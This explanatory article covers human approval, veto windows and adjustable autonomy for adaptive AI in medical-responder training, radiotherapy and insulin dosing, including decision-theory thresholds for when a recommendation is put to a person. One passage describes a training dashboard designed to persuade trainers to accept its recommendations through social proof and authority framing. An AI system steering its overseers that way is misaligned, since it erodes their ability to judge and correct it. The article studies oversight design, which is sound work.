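# Human approval and override of adaptive AI systems: which recommendations need sign-off and how autonomy is adjusted

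## What does it mean to adjust how much an AI system decides?

Some AI systems change a process while it is running in response to what they measure, which is called AI-driven adaptation. For example, they make a training exercise harder, redraw a radiotherapy plan or raise an insulin dose. Adjustable autonomy means that the share of these decisions the system may make alone can change during use. The subject grew out of research on aircraft, industrial plants and remote-controlled vehicles, and most of its vocabulary is older than the AI systems it now describes.

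A trainee paramedic is treating a mannequin in a simulated disaster. Sensors on the trainee's body measure heart activity and the skin's electrical conductance, and software uses these signals to estimate stress. The trainer sees an on-screen message that stress is below the 70% threshold and that a loud siren would raise it, and must decide whether to turn the siren on. *Adaptive Realities* (Pretolesi, Regal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for training medical first responders.

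The siren is a *recommendation*, meaning a single proposed adaptation that the system may apply by itself, put to an expert or withhold. If nothing happens until the trainer presses "accept", the recommendation needs *sign-off*, or explicit approval. If the siren will start in ten seconds unless the trainer stops it, those ten seconds are a *veto window*. An *override* is any act that blocks, replaces, stops or reverses what the system proposes or does, such as refusing the siren or switching it off halfway through. The *safety envelope* is the set of preset limits on what the system may change and how far. It might cap the siren's volume or rule out new stressors in the first two minutes.

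### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The report contained a ten-step scale of automation, the first of many such taxonomies according to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019). Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains the motive: people at the time tended to think of automation as all or nothing. Applied to the siren, the scale runs like this:

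| Level | What the computer does | The siren |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The trainer thinks of the siren unaided |
| 2 | Lists every option | The screen shows all the stressors in the scenario |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three stressors |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen names the siren, and the trainer starts it by hand |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Pressing "accept" starts the siren |
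| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | A countdown runs, then the siren starts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The siren starts and a notice appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The siren starts, and the trainer has to ask why |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | The siren starts, perhaps with a notice |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The siren starts, and the trainer has no say |

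If the trainer doesn't respond to a recommendation, the siren stays off at level 5 but sounds at level 6. This difference is important, but it can be invisible in a demonstration because the two levels give the same result as long as the trainer reads every recommendation and answers in time. It appears when the trainer is busy with a second trainee or the tablet loses its connection.

A little arithmetic shows the size of the gap. Suppose the trainer gets to a share *a* of the recommendations in time, and has a miss rate *m*, the miss rate being the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer approves. Under sign-off, a wrong recommendation takes effect with probability *a* × *m*. Under a veto window the probability is (1 − *a*) + *a* × *m*, because everything the trainer does not reach goes ahead too. With *a* = 0.8 and *m* = 0.3, that makes 24% against 44%. The same 20 points count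 in favour of the veto window when the recommendation is right, since sign-off loses every good siren that the trainer never got round to approving. So the choice turns on how often the system is wrong and on whether a wrong action costs more than a missed one, and the answer for a siren may well differ from the answer for insulin. (All this assumes that the trainer looks equally hard in both arrangements, which is not obvious.)

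Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the scale "mind-limiting" because a single line from human control to computer autonomy implies that more of one means less of the other. Shneiderman puts automation and human control on separate axes and wants designers to aim for high levels of both. The siren example partly supports this view. A system that starts the siren automatically leaves the trainer far more control if the trainer chose its limits and has a stop button in reach. Yet the system is at level 7 with or without those controls, provided it reports what it did.

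In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber over the evidence for such models, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that the models' predictions may not match how operators of complex systems behave. Sheridan's book says the scale in the original report was never intended as design guidance. It seems safest to treat the levels as a vocabulary that people can use to describe an arrangement precisely enough to argue about it, but not to determine which arrangement will work.

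### One system, several levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In the siren example, the sensors gather data and the software estimates stress without the trainer's help. The software also does most of the deciding, since it picks the siren from the available stressors, and a person is needed only at the acting stage.

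The US Army's THAAD system, which intercepts ballistic missiles, has the same profile. According to *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007), its automation is relatively high in the first three stages and low in the last, so a human controls the execution of each action.

Those three researchers would also limit the automation of deciding. They argue that gathering and analysis can be automated to a very high level, but deciding only to a moderate one unless the system is 100% reliable, which it rarely is. They reason that a person given organised information still weighs the options with the raw data in view. If the tool has already weighed and ranked the options, the person may stop looking for alternatives.

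This is persuasive, though the border between analysis and decision is less clear than the model suggests. "Stress is below the threshold" is an analysis, but combined with a standing rule to add a stressor when stress is low, it is very nearly a decision. A trainer who approves the siren without seeing the pulse trace controls the last stage but depends on the software for the earlier ones.

Some evidence suggests that practitioners want mixed levels of automation, though it comes from only four experts. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) showed two naval experts two interfaces for supervising uncrewed boats, one more automated than the other. Neither was preferred in every situation. The team then built a mixed version that gathered and interpreted sensor data largely on its own, ranked possible actions for the operator, and separated safety-critical actions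 from routine manoeuvres. Two other experts assessed it, and their preferences again varied with the stage and the context.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawmakers often use a coarser scheme, based on where the person stands relative to the system's cycle of observing and acting. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, define it clearly:

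- With a human *in the loop*, the system takes no action without a person's approval. This suits separate decisions with plenty of time between them, such as planning a trajectory.
- With a human *on the loop*, the system acts independently while a person receives updates and gives guidance. This suits work that moves too fast for approval of every step.
- With a human *out of the loop*, the system acts alone, perhaps after some initial instructions. This may suit a vehicle that cannot communicate regularly with its operator.

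*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, adds plain human control as a fourth category. It also defines "out of the loop" more strictly, requiring the application to act fully autonomously under all conditions, including errors and unexpected events.

On the ten-level scale, a person is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at levels 6 and 7, and out of the loop at level 10. Levels 8 and 9 are hard to place because a person who hears nothing about an action can hardly intervene in it.

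In practice people use these labels loosely. Van Tuijn and colleagues' naval design has a "human-approved execution" mode, which they class as in the loop. In that mode the system acts either after explicit approval or when a visible countdown runs out. In the second case no human has approved the action, and by Hobbs and Li's definition it is on the loop. Pretolesi and colleagues likewise use "human-in-the-loop" for a whole arrangement in which small, low-risk adaptations may go ahead without the trainer. A reader who sees the phrase in a brochure or regulation may therefore need to check what the system does if nobody responds.

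### Who changes the level

The level of automation can also change during use. In *adaptable* automation, the person changes the level. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the example of an aircraft autopilot whose level the operator can adjust at any time. In *adaptive* automation, the system changes it in response to a critical event, the operator's performance or physiological signs of overload.

Adaptive automation is easy to confuse with AI-driven adaptation. When a siren starts because the trainee is too relaxed, the system is adapting the exercise. Adaptive automation changes who decides whether to start the siren, as when a dashboard stops asking for approval because the trainer is overloaded.

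The trigger for changing how much a system decides can be simple. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, describes an early study by Chu and Rouse in which a computer took over decisions once other tasks had piled up. The threshold was one waiting task if the operator was steering by hand and three if an autopilot was steering.

A critical event triggers the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system. The pilot flies, and the system takes control only when a crash is imminent and a human pilot would already have pulled up. It then rolls the wings level and climbs hard. Here the machine overrides the person, which reverses the usual arrangement. Hobbs and Li credit the system with saving 13 pilots and point out that it contains no machine learning.

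*The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* uses the term *invocation authority* for the power to switch automation on. A system can have more or less of this power. For example, it might propose to handle the next ten minutes alone and wait for the trainer's consent, which is level 5 applied to the system's own autonomy. The main argument for letting the system decide is that an overloaded person has no attention to spare for settings. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report the standard objection that a system becomes harder to predict when it changes its own role.

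### Control before, during and after use

An approval button is only one of the places where an expert can exert control. Pretolesi and colleagues distinguish three.

Before the session, experts define the safety envelope by limiting how intense a stressor may be or how much time pressure the exercise may apply, and by specifying which adaptations the system may propose. A trainer can edit these rules without a programmer.

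During the session, the trainer approves, modifies or vetoes the system's recommendations. The system's confidence is its stated probability that an estimate or recommendation is right. When confidence is low or the sensor data degrade, the system switches to a *safe default*, a low-risk state or action chosen for such cases. For the siren, that would presumably mean leaving the exercise as it is.

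Afterwards the trainer can review a log of every recommendation, the reason given for it and the response. This review comes too late for the trainee who has just finished, but the trainer can use it to change the envelope for the next one.

These forms of control fail in different ways. Limits set beforehand hold even when the trainer is looking elsewhere, but they cover only what somebody foresaw. A trainer in the room can catch problems nobody foresaw, but has to keep watching. Bainbridge gives a reason to do as much as possible before and after use. People can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't hurried, but they do worse under time pressure, and approval during use requires their judgement when they have the least time to decide.

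### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Bainbridge's paper on process plants and flight decks remains the classic case against assuming that a human supervisor makes an automated system safe. Bainbridge starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

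Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. It also requires a sense of what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get that sense, but an operator who must act on an alarm immediately doesn't have that time. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so an operator who is out of practice has to do a job that requires more skill than normal.

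Watching is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring a written log does not fix this, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

Designers install a computer because it makes the decision better than the operator, but they also ask the operator to check that it is deciding well. If the two disagree, it is unclear whose answer should stand. Bainbridge calls this checking "an impossible task" and thinks the operator can at most make a general judgement about whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. The last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to practise.

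Not all of this applies to the trainer and the siren. At level 5, the trainer answers a recommendation every few minutes rather than watching a still display, so the half-hour limit matters less than at levels 6 and 7, where whole sessions might pass with no reason to step in. The checking problem is more difficult, because if the software reads stress better than the trainer can, the trainer has little reason to dispute its estimate. But the trainer knows things that no sensor detects, such as what the exercise is for, or that this trainee is calm because she has done the job for ten years. Overrides make most sense where the expert has that kind of knowledge.

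Even people who have kept all their skills can show *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. For example, the trainer might see the trainee's hands shaking, read on the screen that stress is low, and still press "accept". Experienced trainers did much the same in an experiment. The opposite failure is *disuse*, when people ignore a system that is right because they distrust it. Both are hard to spot afterwards, because a log that records only the trainer's choice looks the same whether or not the trainer thought about it.

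## How do systems in use divide decisions between the AI and the expert?

How much a system leaves to the expert depends partly on how much time the expert has to decide. A trainer has seconds or minutes to judge the siren. A clinician approves a radiotherapy plan while the patient lies on the treatment table, and a doctor adjusting insulin settings may have weeks between changes.

### Stressors for trainee first responders

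The siren system grew out of Med1stMR, an EU-funded project that prepares medical first responders for incidents with many casualties. The trainee works on ADAM-X, an electronic mannequin, inside a virtual or partly virtual disaster scene. The wearable sensors include an ECG, which records the heart's electrical signal, and the mannequin sends data such as blood pressure and the depth of chest compressions.

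Pretolesi and colleagues estimate stress for every five-second window with a random forest, an algorithm that combines the predictions of many decision trees. When stress leaves the target band, a second program, the recommender, uses records of how trainees reacted to earlier events, such as rain starting in the scene, to look for a change that would bring it back. It might propose an uncooperative bystander, an aggressive dog or a worsening patient, or the removal of an existing stressor.

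During the live session, the trainer has one screen showing video of the scene, the current stress state, a running ECG and a coloured timeline of stress levels. It also shows scores for accuracy, response time and collaboration, which refresh every minute. The suggestion appears with its reason, and the trainer can accept, modify or reject it. An accepted change takes effect at once. The stress estimate is only seconds old, but the performance scores may be nearly a minute old, so the live video is probably the trainer's best way to check the estimate.

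It is unclear how much of this ran with real trainees. Pretolesi and colleagues describe the pipeline as implemented end to end, but they list the status of the study that produced it as a specified architecture and a deployment plan. They also report emphasising unsupervised methods, which look for patterns without labelled examples, because early data were sparse. In that passage, they describe the random forest as only part of an "evolving stack".

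### Which changes wait for the trainer

The trainer must sign off on high-impact changes and on recommendations the system is very unsure about. Small, low-risk changes may go ahead without sign-off, but the system monitors the results, and the changes can be undone (*rollback*).

Low confidence is therefore a reason to ask the trainer, but it also triggers the safe default. The two rules are compatible if doubtful recommendations go to the trainer and bad sensor data stop recommendations altogether, but that is only one reading. A bigger difficulty is that Pretolesi and colleagues give no example cases, no definition of impact and no threshold for uncertainty, so it is unclear whether a siren, for example, is high-impact. In another passage, they describe the system's recommendations in general as subject to the trainer's approval.

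According to the 2026 article, joint design work and prototype tests with trainers specified which recommendations need sign-off. *Human in the Loop for XR Training* (Pretolesi, Zechner and colleagues, 2023) presented this stage of the project as a preliminary study. Its abstract describes trainers who monitor and control sessions remotely, tailor feedback to performance data and customise scenarios. These powers cover the whole session and don't settle which recommendations must wait for approval. A developer working from the 2026 article would have to decide where a small change ends and a large one begins.

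The trainers' preferences suggest roughly which changes would need sign-off. The project began by exploring full automation, but workshops with trainers changed its direction. They wanted to consent before a new stressor entered the scene and to have a quick veto when the situation shifted. By that standard, the siren and most of the recommender's other proposals need sign-off. Automatic changes would presumably be minor, such as slightly adjusting the volume of a siren that is already sounding.

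One reason for keeping the trainer involved was accountability, as trainers wanted a record of who had changed what. *Persuasive XR Training* (Pretolesi and Zechner) lists the features they asked for, including advance notice of scheduled events and the final say over changes. The paper adds that the best level of stress for learning is hard to find and may vary from person to person, so a trainer should check the system's suggestions. Noisy sensors are another reason, since a fully automatic system would respond to a false reading from a loose electrode as if the trainee were frightened.

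Pretolesi and Zechner also designed the dashboard to persuade trainers to follow the recommendations. Their techniques included showing that a stressor had worked in past sessions (social proof) and presenting the system as a training expert (authority). This is in tension with giving the trainer the final say, because an interface built to raise acceptance makes it harder to tell whether a trainer who accepts a recommendation agrees with it.

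Trainers pointed out that persuasive reasons could mislead, so the team toned down the reasons and put confidence and data-quality flags near the accept button. Pretolesi, the lead author, admits to being fooled by plausible explanations while testing the interfaces.

Pretolesi and colleagues also conclude that their approach improves learning outcomes, but the studies they describe don't show this. One study produced a prototype and a plan for questionnaires on the quality and acceptance of its recommendations. Another specified the full platform's architecture. A trial of misleading suggestions measured acceptance and trust, and a comparison of display types measured trust, workload and perceived performance among people working with a search-and-rescue robot. The evidence does indicate that trainers helped to shape the design. Showing better learning would require training one group with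 adaptive scenarios and another with fixed ones, then testing the skills of both. The team lists retention and transfer of skills as future work.

### A new radiotherapy plan while the patient waits

Radiotherapy patients usually receive their dose over many sessions, and their organs move between them. A bladder that is fuller than yesterday, or gas in the rectum, can shift a tumour out of the place where the original scan showed it. The traditional remedy is to irradiate a margin around the target. *Online adaptive radiotherapy* instead produces a new plan at the session itself, with the patient on the table. Several recent clinical series used Ethos, a treatment system made by the company Varian, which works roughly like this:

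1. A scan shows the anatomy of the day.
2. An AI model outlines nearby organs such as the bladder and rectum. A therapist or physician corrects the outlines.
3. The software uses these organs to position the outline of the target, and a clinician corrects that too.
4. The software calculates two plans. The *scheduled plan* is the original plan recalculated on today's anatomy, and the *adapted plan* is a new one optimised for it.
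5. A clinician compares the two, chooses one and approves it. A separate program checks the dose.
6. A second scan shows whether anything has moved too far in the meantime, and treatment begins.

In step 5, clinicians nearly always choose the adapted plan, usually roughly 90–95% of the time according to the review *Development of CBCT-Guided Online Adaptive Radiotherapy* (2026). Three hospital series found shares at or above the top of that range. *Optimizing Workflow for Cone Beam Computed Tomography-Based Online Adaptive Radiation Therapy* (Kalinauskaite, Künzel and colleagues, 2025) covers 34 prostate cancer patients in Berlin. The other two series each had 30 cervical cancer patients. *Moderately Hypofractionated Online Adaptive Radiotherapy for Cervical Cancer* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers patients in Beijing who received fewer, larger doses than usual, and *Cone beam computed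 tomography guided online adaptive radiotherapy for cervical Cancer* (Barten, Goudschaal and colleagues, 2026) covers patients in Amsterdam.

| Series | Sessions | Corrections to the outlines | Adapted plan chosen | Time per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalinauskaite and colleagues, prostate | 613 | Target corrected in 11%, 51% or 61% of sessions, depending on the workflow | 95% | Median 24 minutes in the room |
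| Zeng and colleagues, cervix | 510 | Physician reviewed and edited them; no rate reported | 99.4% | Mean 23 minutes from first scan to end of beam |
| Barten and colleagues, cervix | 744 | Needed in every patient, and in most sessions | All but one session | Median 33 minutes in the room |

Clinicians in Beijing had good reason to choose the adapted plan about 99% of the time. The scheduled plan gave too little coverage to the target region around the uterus in 363 of the 510 sessions, while the adapted plan did so in only 21. Such a high approval rate may mean that reviewers have stopped checking, but these clinicians rejected the adapted plan three times, once because the patient's bowel preparation was inadequate, once because the plan covered the target poorly, and once because organs had moved and would have received too much radiation.

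In step 5, however, the software scores both plans against the same outlines. If an outline is wrong, the adapted plan will fit the wrong shape and may still get the better score. Clinicians therefore influence the plan mainly by correcting the outlines before this step. They correct the AI constantly and then approve the result, so counting only their final choices would suggest that they almost never disagree with it.

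### Where the corrections go

Kalinauskaite and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the correction work, aiming to reduce the physician's share. In the simplest, the AI outlined the bladder and rectum, therapists corrected those outlines, and physicians then had to correct the target in 61% of sessions. When therapists also corrected the prostate outline, this fell to 51%. In the last version, therapists also reviewed the seminal vesicles and, in most cases, the bowel, and the software derived the target from the organ outlines by fixed rules. Physicians then made corrections in 11% of sessions.

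Much of the work had moved to the therapists. They corrected the prostate outline in 82% of the sessions where they reviewed it, and the bowel outline in about nine out of ten. Their median review time was 4.3 minutes in the last version, compared with 2.2 in the simplest, while review of the target took 2.5 minutes instead of 5.6. Total session time did not differ significantly. In the last version, physicians also could not edit the target directly. They had to go back and change an organ outline instead, which may have discouraged small corrections. The team infers that therapists could have handled 89% of these sessions alone, but in the trial an oncologist and a physicist had to approve each adapted plan before treatment.

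Careful checking has an unusual drawback here, because the patient's body keeps changing while the expert works. In the Berlin series, each extra minute between the first and second scans multiplied the odds of a visible change in the target area by about 1.1, so ten extra minutes would multiply them by about 2.6.

In the Amsterdam series, reviewing the outlines took a median of ten minutes and accounted for much of the variation in session length. Just before treatment, part of the uterus lay outside the planned area in 8% of sessions. In five sessions it was so far out that staff had to restart the whole process. An expert who spends longer perfecting the outlines may approve a plan for anatomy that has already changed, which the second scan is meant to catch.

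Barten and colleagues would like to reserve manual corrections mainly for cases where coverage of the target is at risk. They concede that nobody yet knows which edits affect the plan's quality and which only add work. A high correction rate could therefore mean that the AI draws poor outlines, or that clinicians correct outlines that were already good enough.

Another way to save expert time is to adapt less often. In *Diagnostic CT–guided online adaptive radiotherapy for locally advanced colon cancer* (2026), staff made a new plan only if the target had changed shape enough to compromise its coverage. They did so in 48 of 200 sessions (24%), and in the others patients received the original plan. A rule written in advance therefore determines whether there is a recommendation to review. This saves a good deal of reviewing, but an expert also needs to check the rule.

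### When therapists must call a physician

Hospitals differ in who approves adaptations. In *Clinical experience with an online adaptive radiotherapy for prostate cancer* (2026), a therapist starts the automatic outlining and calls the physician by radio to check the result. The adaptation time includes any wait for the physician. At the lung cancer clinic in *Leveraging CT-based online adaptive radiotherapy for dose escalation in hypofractionated radiotherapy* (2026), a physician leads the first session and at least one a week, and physicists lead the others. Its staff consider this safe because only an attending physician may redraw the target. When a physicist leads, the software can move the target outline but cannot reshape it.

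Amsterdam goes further by letting radiation therapists, who operate the machine, run most sessions themselves. They follow a traffic-light protocol with set limits for outlines, doses and changes in anatomy. They continue on green or orange, but orange also requires them to consult an oncologist, physicist or other expert after the treatment. On red, they stop at once and call the oncologist or physicist. For cervical cancer, the therapists first complete ten supervised sessions, and specialists supervise each new patient's first five sessions.

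The hospital's bladder cancer series shows how often the therapists called. Goudschaal, Azzarouali and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical implementation of RTT-only CBCT-guided online adaptive focal radiotherapy for bladder cancer*, followed 14 patients through 280 sessions. An oncologist and a physicist attended each patient's first session. In the remaining 266, therapists called for help 46 times, or about one session in six:

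- They called the physicist alone 23 times, mainly because the machine's output for the new plan differed from that for the original.
- They called the oncologist alone 14 times, mostly with questions about the outline of the small bowel.
- They called both 9 times, for problems such as spots of excessive dose or a tumour only just inside the margin.

A protocol like this works only if the therapist notices that something is amiss. To test the therapists' judgement, an oncologist later reviewed their tumour outlines from 84 sessions. The oncologist agreed with 51, would have moved 22 by less than 3 mm, and would have moved the other 11 by 3 to 6 mm. All 84 tumours were still within the margin that the plan irradiates. The margin works here as a safety envelope, absorbing errors that the person approving the plan didn't catch. (Varian funded the study, and the review left out the lymph nodes,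 which were also new to the therapists.)

Data on patient outcomes are scarcer. *Transition from Oncologist- to Therapist-Led MRI-Guided Ultra-Hypofractionated Adaptive Prostate Radiation Therapy* (Moreira, Rosewall and colleagues, 2026) compared 78 patients in Toronto whose daily plans were adapted by an oncologist with 88 later patients whose plans were adapted by therapists. In the later group, an oncologist attended each patient's first session and returned only if the therapists raised a concern. Radiation doses were nearly the same in both groups. After three years, 93.5% of the oncologist-led group and 95.0% of the therapist-led group had no recurrence on blood tests.

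Moderate or worse urinary side effects during treatment were more common in the therapist-led group (27% against 9%), probably because more of that group already had such symptoms beforehand (43% against 17%). After adjustment for earlier symptoms, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), and it did not persist after treatment. The study did not assign patients at random, so it cannot rule out a small effect of the change in staff.

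Some hospitals can't legally adopt this arrangement. *Online adaptive radiotherapy* (Shepherd, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that rules in the UK, Canada, Australia and several European countries make it easier to delegate plan approval to trained therapists, while other countries reserve legal responsibility for adaptive decisions for physicians or physicists. The same software may therefore need a different approver in another country.

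### Advice on insulin doses

People with type 1 diabetes depend on insulin from a pump or injections, and the right amount varies with meals, activity and other factors. Many wear a sensor that reports their glucose every few minutes. An insulin adviser analyses these readings and past doses, then recommends new settings. It may also suggest a change of habit, such as taking doses at more regular times.

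An early test, a randomised trial published by Revital Nimri and colleagues in 2020, compared advisory software called DreaMed Advisor Pro with physicians at specialised academic centres. The 108 participants, aged 10 to 21, all used insulin pumps. Every three weeks for six months, half received dose adjustments guided by the software and half received them from physicians.

The software group spent 50.2% of the time in the target glucose range and the physician group 51.6%, according to Healio's *AI-based decision support tool optimizes insulin use for youths* (2020). The software therefore met the trial's standard for being no worse than physicians. Glucose was dangerously low 1.3% of the time with the software and 1.0% with physicians. The physician group had three severe adverse events and the software group had none, but there were too few events to support a conclusion.

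The trial shows that the software's advice could match that of specialists, though both groups spent about half their time outside the target range. It is less informative about oversight, because Healio describes the doses as "guided by" the software, which leaves open whether a physician approved each change. The review *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* also notes that the developers did not fully disclose how the algorithm works. A physician who disagreed with a dose would have had trouble finding out why the software proposed it.

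The physician's role is clearer in a later hospital trial. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven randomised trials, one of which tested software that advised physicians on insulin doses for inpatients with type 2 diabetes in China. Over five days, patients whose physicians had the software's advice spent 76.4% of the time with their blood glucose in the target range. Patients whose doses came from senior endocrinologists spent 73.6% of the time in range, a difference that could be due to chance.

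Physicians adopted 98.9% of the recommendations, so the result is close to what the software would have achieved alone. The advice was evidently good on average, but the adoption rate can't show whether physicians would have stopped a bad dose.

Other projects remove the clinician from routine decisions. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (2025) tested an app that gives weekly dose recommendations to adults who inject insulin. In a 12-week randomised trial with 84 participants, the app lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over recent months, by 0.40 percentage points more than a simple dose calculator did. No participant had severe low blood sugar. *Decision Support Tool for Self-Management of Insulin Dosing in Type 1 Diabetes*, by Nimri, Weizman Demri and colleagues, tested the feasibility and safety of sending recommendations straight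 to patients. The patient then becomes the expert, who knows more than any clinician about yesterday's meals and exercise but may be less able to recognise an unsafe dose.

Fully automatic pumps deliver individual doses without anyone approving them. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a pilot in which six adults used one for a week. Even when users didn't announce their meals, glucose stayed in range 67.7% of the time. Because the pilot was so small and made no statistical comparison, it shows only that the arrangement is feasible.

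### Time, reversibility and approval

An automatic insulin pump delivers doses without sign-off, even though insulin, like radiation, cannot be taken back once the patient has received it. Reversibility alone therefore does not determine who approves. A person could hardly approve an insulin dose every few minutes, day and night. Each dose is also small, and the pump can soon correct itself using the next glucose reading. A radiotherapy session delivers a large dose with no such chance for correction, so a qualified person approves the plan even though the patient has to lie still and wait.

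| Decision | Time available | Can anyone undo it? | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New stressor in a training exercise | Seconds to minutes | Mostly: the trainer can remove it, but the trainee has already felt it | The trainer |
| Small, low-risk change to the exercise | None beforehand | Yes, by rollback | Nobody beforehand |
| Radiotherapy plan for the day | Part of a session of roughly 20 to 35 minutes | Only until the beam starts | An oncologist and a physicist, or trained therapists who call them when the protocol requires it |
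| Insulin advice in hospital | Hours to days | Future doses yes, insulin already given no | A physician |
| Insulin advice sent to the patient | Days to weeks | Future doses yes, insulin already taken no | The patient, by following it or not |
| Dose from a fully automatic pump | Minutes at most | No, but the pump can reduce the next dose | Nobody, for individual doses |

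## Which recommendations should wait for a person's approval?

Pretolesi and colleagues want high-impact and very uncertain recommendations to go to the trainer, but they don't say how much impact or uncertainty is enough. Decision theory can provide thresholds if someone estimates how often the system is right and how bad each kind of mistake is.

### A threshold for acting

The best-known version of the calculation comes from LookOut, an email assistant described in Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). LookOut read the messages a person opened in Microsoft Outlook and helped to schedule meetings. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. The program then had to decide whether to open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

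There are four possible outcomes, because the program either acts or doesn't, and the user either wants the action or doesn't. Horvitz gives each outcome a *utility*, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. The same scheme works for a system that proposes a higher insulin dose. The numbers here are invented:

| | The higher dose is right | The higher dose is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system raises the dose | 1 | 0 |
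| The system leaves the dose alone | 0.9 | 1 |

Leaving the dose unchanged when it should go up carries a small penalty (0.1), because glucose stays too high for a while. The penalty for raising it wrongly is ten times as large, because glucose may fall dangerously low.

Let *p* be the probability that the higher dose is right. The expected utility of acting is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0, which is *p*. The expected utility of leaving the dose alone is *p* × 0.9 + (1 − *p*) × 1, or 1 − 0.1*p*. The two are equal when *p* = 1/1.1, about 0.91, so the system should act only when *p* is above that threshold.

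In general, the threshold is *h* / (*h* + *b*), where *b* is how much better acting is than doing nothing when the action is right, and *h* is how much worse acting is when the action is wrong. If a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 50%.

The threshold also depends on the situation. Horvitz points out that it rises when the user is absorbed in other work, because an unwanted calendar window is then more annoying, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if help doesn't come.

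### Asking as a third option

LookOut could also ask users whether they wanted an appointment. Asking bothers users less than an unwanted appointment would, but it is slower than acting when they do want one. It is therefore usually the best choice when the probability that the user wants an appointment is in the middle of the range. LookOut used two thresholds, doing nothing below the lower one, asking between them and acting above the upper one. Users could enter their own utilities or set the thresholds directly.

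Asking the user works well for email because people are rarely wrong about whether they want to schedule a meeting. A trainer judging whether a siren would help a trainee, or a physician judging whether a dose is safe, can easily be wrong. To apply Horvitz's idea to expert approval, the calculation must also account for the reviewer's mistakes.

### When the reviewer can be wrong

Let *H* be the harm if a wrong recommendation takes effect, *B* the benefit lost if the system withholds a right one, *c* the cost of asking, and *m* the reviewer's miss rate. The cost of asking might be a trainer's attention or the extra minutes a patient spends on the treatment table. If the reviewer never refuses a right recommendation, the expected losses are:

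- **Apply without asking:** (1 − *p*)*H*
- **Ask:** *c* + (1 − *p*)*mH*
- **Withhold:** *pB*

Suppose that *H* = 100, *B* = 10 and *c* = 1, which keeps the ten-to-one ratio of the insulin example. For the miss rate, take 9/17, or about 53%, a figure from an experiment on misleading recommendations. The losses are then:

| Probability that the recommendation is right | Apply | Ask | Withhold | Best choice |
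|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 9.9 | Apply |
| 95% | 5.0 | 3.6 | 9.5 | Ask |
| 50% | 50.0 | 27.5 | 5.0 | Withhold |

When the system is 99% accurate, errors are so rare that catching half of them isn't worth interrupting a person. At 95%, asking for approval is worth it even though the reviewer misses more than half the errors. At 50%, asking is far worse than doing nothing, because half the recommendations are wrong and the reviewer approves most of those.

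Setting the losses equal in pairs gives the thresholds. Asking is better than applying when *p* is below 1 − *c* / (*H*(1 − *m*)), and better than withholding when *p* is above (*c* + *mH*) / (*B* + *mH*). In this example, the system should ask when *p* is between about 86% and 98%.

A reviewer who caught every error would change the lower threshold much more than the upper one. The system should then ask for approval whenever *p* is between 10% and 99%, because even a poor recommendation might be right, and the reviewer would stop it if it were wrong. **Sign-off therefore makes poor recommendations worth showing only if reviewers catch nearly all the errors.** If reviewers miss 53% of errors, the system has to be right at least 86% of the time before its recommendations are worth showing.

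The calculation suggests asking a person about moderately uncertain recommendations and withholding very uncertain ones. This conflicts with the common rule that the least certain recommendations should go to a person, but it would reconcile Pretolesi and colleagues' two rules for low confidence.

The thresholds also depend heavily on the harm. Here *B* is still 10 and *c* is still 1:

| Harm if wrong (*H*) | Ask a perfect reviewer when *p* is between | Ask a reviewer with a 53% miss rate when *p* is between |
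|---|---|---|
| 5 (perhaps a siren) | 10% and 80% | 29% and 57.5% |
| 100 | 10% and 99% | 86% and 98% |
| 1,000 | 10% and 99.9% | 98.3% and 99.8% |

For the siren, a system that is right 60% of the time should act without asking. For the most harmful action, asking is best only in a very narrow range of accuracy, and that range disappears once the penalty for asking, *c*, exceeds (1 − *m*)*HB* / (*H* + *B*). For *H* = 100 and the 53% miss rate, this limit is about 4.3.

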